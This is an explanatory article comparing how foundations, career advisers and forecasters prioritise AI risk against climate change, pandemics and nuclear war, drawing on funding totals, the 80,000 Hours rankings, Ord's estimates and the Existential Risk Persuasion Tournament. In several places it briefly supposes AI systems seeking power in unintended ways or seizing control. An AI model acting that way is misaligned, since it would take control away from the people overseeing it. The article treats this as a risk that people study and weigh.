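# How advocates and funders prioritize AI risk against climate change and other global threats

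## What does it mean to rank AI risk against climate change and other threats?

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The statement does not mention climate change, and its signatories include Bill McKibben, a climate writer and campaigner, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists.

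According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, kept the statement short because he thought a long list of proposals would dilute the message. The reason for dropping climate change is less clear. Commenters offered guesses under *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs Top Academics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. One found the omission odd, since climate was the only major threat the world was handling well, and matching the effort on pandemics would be a low bar for AI. Another called it good tactics because many people would refuse to sign anything that put AI on a par with climate. A third thought AI was more like nuclear and biological weapons than like climate change, with fewer actors and a more sudden kind of disaster.

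Members of the public also compare AI risk with other threats. In polling by the research group Rethink Priorities, 59% of people agreed with the CAIS statement on AI and 26% disagreed. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 36% of those who disagreed said that other problems mattered more, and climate change came up especially often.

Foundations, career advisers and campaign groups compare AI risk with climate change and other threats to decide which should get the next share of their limited money, people or public attention. Their answers differ partly because they disagree about the facts, and partly because they use the same words for different things.

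### Global catastrophe, extinction and existential risk

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, but definitions differ on how large. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites two thresholds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses 10% of the world's population, which is now about 800 million people. The career advisers at 80,000 Hours, in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, estimate that COVID-19 most likely killed over 20 million people and did more than $10 trillion of economic damage. That meets both of the first definition's criteria but falls short of the second threshold by a factor of about forty. The 1918 influenza, which killed between 1% and 5% of the people then alive, also fell short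 of the second threshold, by a factor of between two and ten. Two forecasters who give very different chances of "global catastrophe" may therefore expect the same events and differ only in the cutoff they use.

Extinction is simpler to define but much harder to cause. A disaster would have to kill virtually everyone, in every kind of place people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children.

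Existential risk, a term Bostrom introduced in 2002, covers extinction and also any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) gives a permanent global collapse and a long-lasting worldwide dictatorship as examples. In the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, Congress defined existential risk more narrowly, as the potential for an outcome that would end in human extinction. If AI systems, or a few people armed with them, held power forever while everyone else went on living, that would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition but not under the legal one. The choice of definition probably affects AI's ranking more than that of pandemics, because several of the outcomes that worry AI researchers leave people alive.

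Writers outside this literature use the phrase even more loosely. Jehn and colleagues collected every document that used either term, then had to exclude whole groups of papers, including some that used "existential risk" to refer to a single patient's illness.

### The four threats

AI risk is the danger that AI systems cause mass harm, either because people use them to fight or to develop weapons, or because people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Climate risk is the danger that greenhouse gases heat the planet enough to cause drought, flooding, famine and disease on a scale that societies cannot cope with. Pandemic risk is the danger that a deadly infection spreads across the world, whether it arises in nature, escapes from a laboratory or is released on purpose. Nuclear risk is the danger that states fire nuclear weapons at one another, killing people directly and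 then starving many more as smoke from burning cities blocks the sunlight that crops need.

Nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI are different kinds of threat. A nuclear war either starts or does not, but warming has already begun and gets worse by degrees, so estimating the likelihood of a climate catastrophe requires first choosing a temperature or a death toll. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan et al., 2024), a study by the research organization RAND for the US government, lists AI both as a threat in its own right and as something that makes nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous. In the second role, AI is a risk factor, meaning something that raises the chance of a catastrophe without being the catastrophe itself. The usual example of a risk factor, repeated in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall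 and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), is a war between great powers, which need not end civilization but could push the two sides to build and use weapons that might. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a virus, one ranker might count the deaths under AI and another under pandemics.

### Likelihood, severity and the next dollar

A person who says that one threat "ranks above" another may mean that it is more likely, that it would do more harm, or that one more dollar or worker would do more to reduce the danger. A threat's high rank on one of these measures is a poor guide to its rank on the others.

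The ranking of threats can depend on whether they are compared by likelihood, death toll, or how much new money would help. In a hypothetical world with three threats, a flood is fairly likely and would kill 10 million people, a crop blight is unlikely and would kill 200 million, and a comet is very unlikely and would kill 2 billion. Governments have already built the obvious flood defenses, so more money would bring only small improvements. Hardly anyone works on the blight, and a first seed bank of resistant crops would help at once. Nobody has a workable plan for the comet.

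| Invented threat | Chance this century | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Cut in the chance from an extra $100 million | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 30% | 10 million | 3 million | 0.1 percentage points | 10,000 |
| Blight | 5% | 200 million | 10 million | 0.1 percentage points | 200,000 |
| Comet | 1% | 2 billion | 20 million | 0.0001 percentage points | 2,000 |

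The flood is the most likely of the three threats, followed by the blight and then the comet. The comet is the most severe, followed by the blight and then the flood, and ranking by expected deaths (the chance multiplied by the toll) happens to give the same order. The next $100 million would do the most good if spent on the blight, then the flood, then the comet. All three orders are correct, but a donor who used the wrong one could waste most of the gift, because $100 million averts a hundred times as many expected deaths when spent on the blight as on the comet.

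The last column is the reduction in an event's chance of happening multiplied by the deaths if it happens. It doesn't account for how money can also reduce the number of deaths. Shelters and food stocks, for example, don't prevent a war but save people once one has begun.

The order of real hazards can also depend on whether they are ranked by frequency or by how much prevention could achieve. Willis and colleagues estimate that the largest volcanic eruptions occur about once every 15,000 years, and impacts by objects about three kilometers across about once every 10 million years. But engineers have experimental ways to deflect an incoming object if astronomers spot it early, and nobody knows a credible way to stop an eruption. Money for prevention could therefore do more about impacts, even though they are much rarer, while money for volcanoes would have to go to warnings, evacuation and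 recovery.

Funders usually most want to know what effect their next dollar would have, but that is usually the hardest thing to find out. Nobody can measure how much a grant lowers the odds of an AI catastrophe or nuclear war, so people who rank these risks instead estimate how large a problem is, how readily it yields to effort, and how little effort it already gets. These are the criteria of the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. *Evaluation Frameworks*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends them as a proxy when the real effect can't be measured, but objects that people over-apply them. It argues that people mostly choose between particular projects, and that a project can be poor even in a promising field.

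### The next dollar and the whole budget

A ranking on the margin compares how much good the next dollar would do for each problem, taking what everyone else already does as given. A lower-ranked problem may still deserve as much money in total, or more.

For example, suppose governments in the invented world have spent $40 billion on flood defenses, which cut the chance of the flood from 95% to 30% and so prevent 6.5 million expected deaths. Suppose also that plant breeding could never bring the chance of the blight below 4%, so it could prevent at most 2 million more. The next $100 million should still go to the blight. But a government that took this ranking as advice to move the whole flood budget to the blight would lose 6.5 million expected lives to save at most 2 million.

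*Strategic Cause Selection*, by the large grantmaker Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), reports that cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis and gets roughly a hundred times the research money. On those figures, cancer gets about twelve times as much research funding per death, which is a reason to look hard at tuberculosis when deciding where the next grant goes. Yet if research spending per death were equal, cancer would still get about eight times as much in total. Deaths are a crude guide to the right amount, but tuberculosis can be the better choice for the next grant even if cancer should get more money overall.

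Climate change is often treated like cancer in these comparisons, as a serious problem that already receives a lot of funding. 80,000 Hours ranks it below AI and engineered pandemics, though it also calls work on climate change an important way to help future generations. 80,000 Hours gives it a lower rank partly because it seems less likely to end civilization, and partly because governments and donors already spend far more on it. That existing spending matters to someone choosing a career, but it gives a finance ministry no reason to cut its climate budget.

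Marginal rankings also go out of date, sometimes because people act on them. Coefficient Giving estimates that lead poisoning kills over 1.5 million people a year, and that donors were giving only $10–15 million a year to prevent it. In 2024 it launched a fund that gave $42 million in its first year, more than tripling the previous rate of giving. An individual donor hardly affects the marginal value of further donations, but a funder of that size changes it with a single program and so has to keep updating its rankings.

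### Who makes the rankings, and what they use them for

Foundations rank causes to decide which fields to fund. Coefficient Giving regards that choice as the most important decision a philanthropist makes, and thinks most donors make it by habit or personal attachment. Its staff have looked at hundreds of candidate causes since 2012. They start with a quick survey and a few conversations with experts. If a cause looks promising, they write a longer review, sometimes with exploratory grants, to find out whether it has enough good projects to fund. They commit money for several years only after that review, when they also hire someone to run the program and find grants.

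80,000 Hours publishes its ranked list of problems for people choosing a career, and tells them not to follow it mechanically. Even a reader who agrees with the whole ranking should prefer an excellent opening on a second-tier problem to a mediocre one on the top problem, and a good economist should look for a way to use economics before retraining as a biologist. For donors, Giving What We Can's *Choosing a cause* recommends comparing causes by scale, tractability and need for more funding. The last criterion helps people with modest sums to give consider what an additional donation would achieve.

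Governments have also begun to compare threats, but they have been more reluctant to rank them. A law of December 2022 requires the US Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk and report to Congress every ten years. Congress named pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and sudden, severe changes to the climate as examples, and included AI only under "emerging technologies". In the first assessment, Willis and colleagues judged each hazard's likelihood, consequences, possible remedies and quality of evidence separately, and did not combine them into one ranking. They found that the direct effects of nuclear weapons are well understood, but that there is little empirical evidence for either the likelihood or the consequences of an AI catastrophe.

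Campaign groups rank threats to persuade people, and simply grouping threats together can be enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* sets natural disasters beside man-made ones to argue that the US government must prepare for both. Other advocates want AI to come first. In a transcript on openparliament.ca, a speaker with a background in technology tells Canadian lawmakers that getting powerful AI right "should likely be the top priority". Such claims seldom specify whether AI is the most probable danger, the worst one, or the one where a legislature's effort would go furthest. The Center for AI Safety asks in its statement for the risk to be made a priority, without claiming how large it is, but the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

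People can endorse the statement without thinking the catastrophe is probable. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard book talk whether they agreed with the statement, using its exact words. They asked separately for the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went on largely unimpeded. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people who completed both surveys agreed that the risk should be a global priority, but only 57% put the chance at 40% or higher. At least a third therefore put the chance below 40% and still agreed that the risk should be a priority. The audience was self-selected and Soares was the speaker, so these percentages don't represent public opinion, but the gap is consistent with people judging the risk's priority separately from its probability.

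## What do advocates and funders now put first?

Donors still give much more to fight climate change than to make AI safe, but the gap has narrowed quickly since 2024. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), a post meant to attract new donors, puts climate philanthropy at roughly $9–15 billion in 2023. It estimates that this was about 20 times what donors gave in 2024 to AI safety, meaning research, policy and advocacy to prevent severe harm from AI.

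Coefficient gives the ratio but no figure for AI. Dividing by 20 gives between $450 million and $750 million, which looks high for 2024. Coefficient is by far the largest funder in the field, and Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports only $168 million of commitments in 2024 for technical safety research, security and building up the field. Either the estimate includes much work that other counts leave out, or the true ratio in 2024 was well above 20.

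### The latest totals

Figures for climate giving usually come from ClimateWorks, a foundation that makes climate grants and tracks those of other funders. Its total for 2023 was $9.3–15.8 billion, according to Newswire's *Climate Giving Surges 20% in 2023* (2025). *Funding trends 2026* (ClimateWorks, 2026) puts the 2024 total at $11.7–18.4 billion, or about 2.1% of all giving worldwide. There is no full count for 2025 yet, but Surabi Menon of ClimateWorks says in an interview that early signs suggest climate giving held firm or grew (*Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*, Menon and Dooley, 2026).

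AI funding has grown much faster. Coefficient's commitments more than doubled to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a list on the Effective Altruism Forum of what eleven funders give, puts the field's total at roughly $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals are rough because many entries are best guesses and some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another. The 2026 figure for Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, is double what it moved in the first half of the year. For comparison, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* repeats an estimate of $9 million for the whole field in 2017.

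If climate giving in 2026 is no higher than it was in 2024, donors now give roughly six to ten times as much to climate change as to AI safety. The gap is smaller if only foundations are counted. Menon puts climate mitigation funding at $6 billion in 2024, which probably excludes individual donors, since ClimateWorks' total including them is at least twice as large. The AI list consists almost wholly of foundations and advisers to the very rich, so the $6 billion is probably the fairer comparison, and it is a little over three times the AI total for 2026. The "20 times" figure, used as a reason to give to AI safety, is out of date.

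The climate total also includes some areas that get little money. More than 70% of the foundation money that went to a single country or region in 2024 went to the United States and Europe. Foundations gave nearly $80 million to food and agriculture across Africa that year, up from $30 million in 2023. Coefficient committed more than four times the 2024 sum to AI in one month. The argument that climate change is already well funded may therefore hold for solar power in Germany but not for farming in Malawi.

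### Pandemics and nuclear war

80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists spend about $1 billion a year on pandemic prevention, and thinks total spending to reduce the chance of the worst pandemics, including by governments, is probably under $10 billion. It had earlier cited an estimate more than ten times as large, but that figure covered global biosecurity funding in general. Pandemics can therefore look well funded or badly neglected, depending on which figure is used to rank them.

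Coefficient's own biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by the time of its update. It gave AI five to six times as much as biosecurity in both 2024 and 2025, so the growth in AI funding did not come at biosecurity's expense, at least at the largest funder.

Nuclear risk gets far less funding than AI risk. Longview co-launched a donor consortium with $10 million to help revive nuclear philanthropy, and began 2026 with four staff making nuclear grants and six making AI grants. Coefficient recently approved $160 million for a single new AI safety organization, Resolution, led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

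### Climate finance is a different kind of number

Climate finance, meaning all public and private investment in climate measures, is far larger than every figure above. The Climate Policy Initiative (2026), a research group, puts it at more than $2 trillion in 2024 and an estimated $2.1 trillion in 2025. Growth has slowed from 30% in 2021 to perhaps 2–3% in 2025, and the group thinks the world needs at least $6.2 trillion a year by 2035.

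The $2 trillion counted as climate finance in 2024 is more than a thousand times AI safety funding, but that ratio overstates the case for putting AI first because the two totals count different kinds of spending. Over $1.2 trillion of the climate total was private money. That includes $332 billion that households spent on things like electric cars, heat pumps and small-scale renewables, often for reasons other than the climate. A comparable figure for AI would include what AI companies spend on making their own systems safe, which all the counts of AI safety funding leave out. The climate total is also in dispute. India's *Methodological Considerations on the Climate Policy Initiative's Global Landscape of Climate Finance*, a submission to the UN's climate body, calls for a closer look at the scope, method and data behind it.

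A wind farm cuts emissions whatever its owners' motives, so climate finance helps show how much work remains. It matters most to an engineer deciding whether the energy transition needs more workers. Philanthropic spending is the better measure for a donor who wants to pay for policy research or campaigning, which investors won't fund.

| What the money is for | Year | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
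| Climate philanthropy | 2023 | $9–15 billion | Coefficient Giving |
| Climate philanthropy | 2024 | $11.7–18.4 billion | ClimateWorks, foundations and individuals |
| Climate philanthropy, probably foundations only | 2024 | $6 billion | Menon and Dooley |
| AI safety | 2024 | $0.45–0.75 billion | Implied by Coefficient Giving's ratio |
| AI safety | 2025 | About $0.55 billion | Sum of the rows in the *AI safety funder bulletin* |
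| AI safety | 2026 | About $1.8 billion, expected | Same |
| Pandemic prevention, philanthropy | Not stated | About $1 billion | 80,000 Hours |
| Climate finance | 2024 | Over $2 trillion | Climate Policy Initiative |
| Climate finance | 2025 | $2.1 trillion | Climate Policy Initiative, early estimate |

### People

Staff numbers have not kept up with funding. 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on aligning and controlling AI, and only tens on many of the other AI risks. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts another 489 full-time staff at 45 organizations that work on AI policy, governance and advocacy. Dividing expected 2026 funding by these roughly 1,500 people gives more than $1 million each. The field has surely grown since, and some of the money pays for computing, but the ratio helps explain why Coefficient now calls staff time, and no longer money, the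 main limit on what it can do.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which is partly a recruitment pitch for Coefficient's AI teams, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that very few people can vet the projects. If that is right, AI safety's shortage of money is easing faster than its shortage of workers. The best causes for donors could then differ from the best causes for people choosing a career, even if everyone agreed about the risks.

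### How 80,000 Hours changed its list

80,000 Hours has put risks from AI at the top of its list since 2016. Climate change stayed among the most pressing problems until October 2024, when 80,000 Hours moved it down to "other pressing problems", next to global health. *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* gives three reasons for the move: climate change already received heavy spending, it posed a lower risk of extinction, and progress on clean technology and policy had made extreme warming less likely.

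80,000 Hours said that political backlash, for example under a second Trump administration, might stall climate spending, but it expected climate change to stay far better funded than the problems it ranks highest even then. That expectation has held so far, and climate finance still grew in 2025, though slowly.

80,000 Hours still wanted the world to spend more on climate change and kept climate jobs on its job board. Factory farming, not AI, moved up to take climate change's place in October 2024. Efforts to address factory farming get about $410 million a year, and 80,000 Hours now ranks the problem roughly level with some smaller existential risks, such as nuclear weapons.

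In June 2025, 80,000 Hours published its next big revision, *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, which added AI-enabled power grabs near the top. In these, a small group uses AI to seize and keep control of one or more countries. Several other AI problems joined or stayed on a list of emerging challenges, including the moral status of digital minds and the gradual loss of human influence to AI systems. 80,000 Hours merged the entry on nuclear weapons into the one on war between great powers. It also removed what it calls "meta" problems, such as improving how institutions make decisions, because they were hard to compare with the rest.

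It added power grabs by the same logic that lowered climate change's priority. It says so few people work on them that they might be a higher priority for a newcomer than the older worry about AI systems seizing power for themselves. As more money and people go into the best-known AI risks, that reasoning should keep shifting the advice toward less crowded ones.

80,000 Hours calls its focus on AI a "significant bet". It accepts that AI progress might plateau or that the risks might be smaller than it thinks, in which case factory farming or global health could deserve more attention. In 2024 it wrote that it was confident its ranking was wrong somewhere. Coefficient Giving has long been its largest donor, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

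### Funders that have turned toward AI

Coefficient gives two main reasons for its speed. Many experts now expect AI that transforms the economy to arrive sooner than they used to think, perhaps within a few years. Coefficient also expects a wave of new donations, so it wants organizations to grow now and be ready to use the money well. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, describes changing his mind in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). He spent most of his time there on global health and doubted that AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. After several years of expecting progress to slow and seeing it continue, he came to treat fast progress as the default. In March 2026 he still warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, but within months Coefficient was on course to triple it.

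The increase does not seem to have reduced funding for other causes. Nearly every Coefficient fund has a bigger budget in 2026, and Coefficient raised that year's allocation for GiveWell's recommended charities, which mostly work in global health, to $1 billion. Commenters under *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* wondered whether cuts to US foreign aid explained the larger allocation, though Coefficient's announcement didn't mention them. On these figures, Coefficient, the biggest funder of AI safety, gives about as much to global health as to AI, partly because it divides its budget among different moral outlooks.

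Some smaller funds have narrowed their scope. In August 2026 EA Funds, which pools donations from people in the effective altruism movement, replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund. The new fund will support work on biological and nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI. According to *Closing the LTFF*, the old fund shut because its managers decided to step back and thought donors had trusted them in particular. The closure was therefore not a judgment on pandemics, though the new fund's narrower scope did reflect a judgment about which risks to prioritize. The new fund mostly gives $10,000 to $150,000 to people and groups starting something new.

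Longview is also closing a public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, which received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025. Giving What We Can explains in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it can't treat its review of the Long-Term Future Fund as an endorsement of the replacement. Small donors who want an expert to spread their money across several catastrophic risks now have fewer options. Donors of more than $100,000 can still choose among Longview's private funds for AI, digital sentience and nuclear weapons policy.

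Among the older funders that cover several risks, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, favors AI the most. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* finds that about 86% of the roughly $34 million the fund gave to 89 organizations in 2025 went to AI and 7% to biosecurity.

### What climate funders do with AI

There is little sign that money for AI safety came from climate work. Foundation giving for climate mitigation rose 30% between 2023 and 2024, as AI safety began to grow quickly. ClimateWorks wants funders to give more, send a larger share to poorer countries, and back projects that also improve people's lives and raise incomes. Clean electricity gets the most of any sector, at $840 million. Menon mentions AI only as another source of electricity demand, alongside air conditioning and electric vehicles.

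Jeff Bezos pledged $10 billion to the Bezos Earth Fund in 2020, to be spent by 2030. The fund has since offered up to $100 million for projects that use AI to help the climate and nature, treating AI as a tool for its existing cause. Founders Pledge, a charity whose members promise to donate part of the proceeds when they sell their companies, has run separate funds for climate change and for global catastrophic risks, so members can support both without the charity having to rank them.

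### AI fortunes pay for AI safety

Much of the expected increase in donations would come from the AI industry. At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held shares and rights to shares in the company worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025. If it gave away one percent of its holdings each year, the annual amount would nearly match the whole field's expected total for 2026.

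Most of that money may go to things other than catastrophic risk. The OpenAI Foundation names curing diseases among its first priorities, along with "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. It is also giving $50 million to 163 American community nonprofits for things like local journalism and help with housing (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The *AI safety funder bulletin* guesses that about $250 million of the $1 billion the foundation plans to give in 2026 will count as AI safety.

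Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, Fortune reported in October 2026 in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. *AI safety philanthropic capital* models future giving from only two sources, the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. It estimates $6.84 billion a year for AI safety strictly defined, slightly more than foundations gave to climate mitigation in 2024. The figure depends on when the owners can sell, how quickly they give, and what they choose to fund. Both sources would also shrink if AI companies lost value.

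Existing donors have ties to the industry too. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, announced in May 2021. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient's money; Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences; and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic. Those four funders and the OpenAI Foundation account for more than three quarters of the money the bulletin expects in 2026. The investors may have since sold or given away their shares.

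Ties between AI safety advocates and AI companies go back at least to DeepMind's early days. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first AI safety organizations, introduced DeepMind's founders to his main donor, Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor. They see a standing tension between reducing AI's dangers and joining or backing the companies that build it.

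One worry is that donors with AI shares will favor research that companies can use and avoid anything that would slow the companies down. Tallinn's published priorities fit this worry poorly, since they include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches, all of which could cost an investor in AI a great deal. The OpenAI Foundation's list of resilience topics fits it better because it contains no such restrictions, though the foundation is less than two years into its new form and may yet broaden the list. Coefficient acknowledges that a field with one dominant donor inherits that donor's blind spots. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, passes up some grants that Coefficient thinks are outstanding, and Coefficient admits that it was slow to expand technical safety research. It tells outside donors that they can find grants two to five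 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI grants. Coefficient is trying to attract those donors, but it is also conceding that the preferences of two people have left gaps.

### Campaigners and the public

Campos and Schiff contrast AI safety, which developed as a technical project among a small elite, with climate change and animal welfare, which campaigners presented early on as social problems and built into mass movements. Polls on climate change are consistent with that history. 80,000 Hours cites a 2022 survey of 21,000 people in 22 countries, in which 36% put climate change and the environment among the world's top three problems, and a 2024 survey in which 89% wanted their governments to do more about climate change.

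Most people in Rethink Priorities' polling also agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority. They could agree without giving up any other priority, while the 22-country survey made respondents choose three problems. Agreement with the 2023 statement is therefore weak evidence that the public would rank AI above climate change, or even near it.

Some critics worry less about climate change than about other harms from AI, and argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems such as bias, surveillance and lost jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its effects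 on society today, or stressed its benefits, and then rated their concern about various AI risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them much more.

The survey is good evidence of how readers think just after seeing a few headlines. It can't settle whether extinction stories crowd out other stories in newspapers or other bills in legislatures, where space and time are limited. It also can't test critics' claim that AI companies stoke fears of extinction to dodge regulation today, because that claim is about politicians.

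No comparable experiment has measured whether worry about AI reduces worry about climate change, and the nearest evidence comes from COVID-19. Psychologists had proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new threat reduces concern about an old one. Darrick Evensen, Lorraine Whitmarsh and colleagues, in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents still rated it a bigger threat than the virus. If a pandemic that confined people to their homes did not reduce their concern about climate change, warnings about future AI seem unlikely to do so, though they may still draw the attention of editors and lawmakers away from it.

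## How likely do experts and forecasters think each catastrophe is?

80,000 Hours moved climate change below AI partly because it thought warming was less likely to cause human extinction. Nobody can check such a judgment against past extinctions, so researchers use expert elicitation, in which they ask specialists for probabilities by a set procedure and combine the answers.

History is a weak guide even to the chance of nuclear war. Some forecasters start from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut for things that have never happened. If n years have passed without an event, its yearly chance is probably below 3 divided by n. In 2022 the world had gone 77 years without a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity, so the yearly chance was probably below about 4%. But a 4% yearly chance adds up to roughly 95% by 2100. Forecasters can't tell from the record whether the chance this century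 is 1% or 50%, so they have to use judgment.

### How expert elicitation works

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The organizers worded the questions so that everyone would read them the same way. One question, reproduced in the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, asked for the chance that incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of all living people within a five-year period, including deaths from nuclear winter. The organizers avoided the phrase "nuclear war" so that forecasters would not have to decide whether a terrorist attack was a war.

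The organizers then choose whom to ask. Specialists know the subject, but few have a scored record of predictions. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Good Judgment (2022), the company that organizes them, says its roughly 180 superforecasters ranked in the top 1–2% of more than 100,000 people who joined a US government research project or made forecasts on the company's public website. Their record covers questions that resolved within about two years, so neither group has shown that it can forecast as far ahead as 2100.

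Each person then answers alone and gives reasons. In the Delphi method, a common procedure, the organizers send everyone the spread of answers with the anonymous reasons behind them, invite revisions, and repeat. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) write in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that repetition lets experts learn from one another without deferring to the most eminent person in the group, and lets anyone who misread the question correct the mistake.

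Finally, the organizers combine the answers, usually by taking the median, which is the middle answer when they are ranked. Suppose five people put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 2% and 50%. The mean is 10.5%, far above four of the five estimates, and the median is 0.4%. A single very high estimate has little effect on the median, so the median also doesn't show how worried that person is. In the XPT, the middle 90% of estimates for human extinction by AI this century ranged from less than one in a million to 37%, excluding a few people who answered zero. A funder who thinks the most worried forecasters have even a small chance of being right should give them more weight than a median does.

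### Ord's estimates

The most widely quoted estimates come from the scholar Toby Ord, who published them in his 2020 book *The Precipice* and restated them in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at 1 in 10 for unaligned AI (AI systems whose goals conflict with ours), 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war. His total for all risks was 1 in 6.

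Ord presents the figures as rough personal judgments. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he asks readers not to treat them as fully objective and says they are meant "to show the right order of magnitude". He also rounded most of them to the nearest factor of ten. They show that he thinks AI is far more dangerous than climate change, but they are too rough to choose between risks that he puts close together, such as AI and engineered pandemics.

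Some writers break a probability into steps, which makes it easier for readers to disagree with them. Rose Hadshar's summary of the XPT's AI forecasts, written with the institute, includes an estimate for 2070 by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He gave a 65% chance that people could build highly capable AI systems that make and carry out plans, and an 80% chance that they would have strong incentives to do so. He gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than versions that look attractive but seek power in unintended ways, and a 65% chance that some systems would seek power in such ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage. Multiplying the four gives about 14%. A reader who thinks the 40% should be 10% would get about 3%.

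In his 2024 talk, Ord said whether each risk had risen or fallen but gave no new numbers. He thought climate risk had fallen because the world was no longer on the worst emissions path and scientists had narrowed the range of warming they expect from a given amount of carbon. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to fighting, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace, had left the field.

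He saw both encouraging and worrying changes in the risks from pandemics and AI. Several COVID-19 vaccines were ready within a year, when experts had expected the first to take at least two, but governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. AI companies had moved from game-playing systems to language models, which learn a great deal about human values from human writing and did not pursue goals of their own by default. The lack of default goals has since become less reassuring, because companies now sell language models as agents. He thought the race among the largest technology companies would make it harder to stop in an emergency, but he also saw that governments had started to take the danger seriously.

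Ord's revision would keep AI first and engineered pandemics second in his ranking. Nuclear war and climate change were tied, but the revision would probably put nuclear war higher.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the much larger XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast dozens of outcomes, from the price of clean hydrogen to human extinction. They first worked alone, then joined teams that debated the questions and wrote up the strongest arguments for higher and lower figures. Participants could revise their forecasts along the way.

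The institute paid participants for accurate forecasts and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts. It could not wait until 2100 to check the answers, so it used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and those who came closest scored best. The theory is that people who weigh the evidence well can also predict what other informed people will conclude. Some evidence suggests that people who do well at this also make accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether the same is true of forecasts many decades ahead.

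The table gives median forecasts for 2100. "Extinction" includes any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. "Catastrophe" means that more than 10% of humanity, now about 800 million people, dies within five years. Specialists are people who work on the threat in that row. Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, and run to about 2120.

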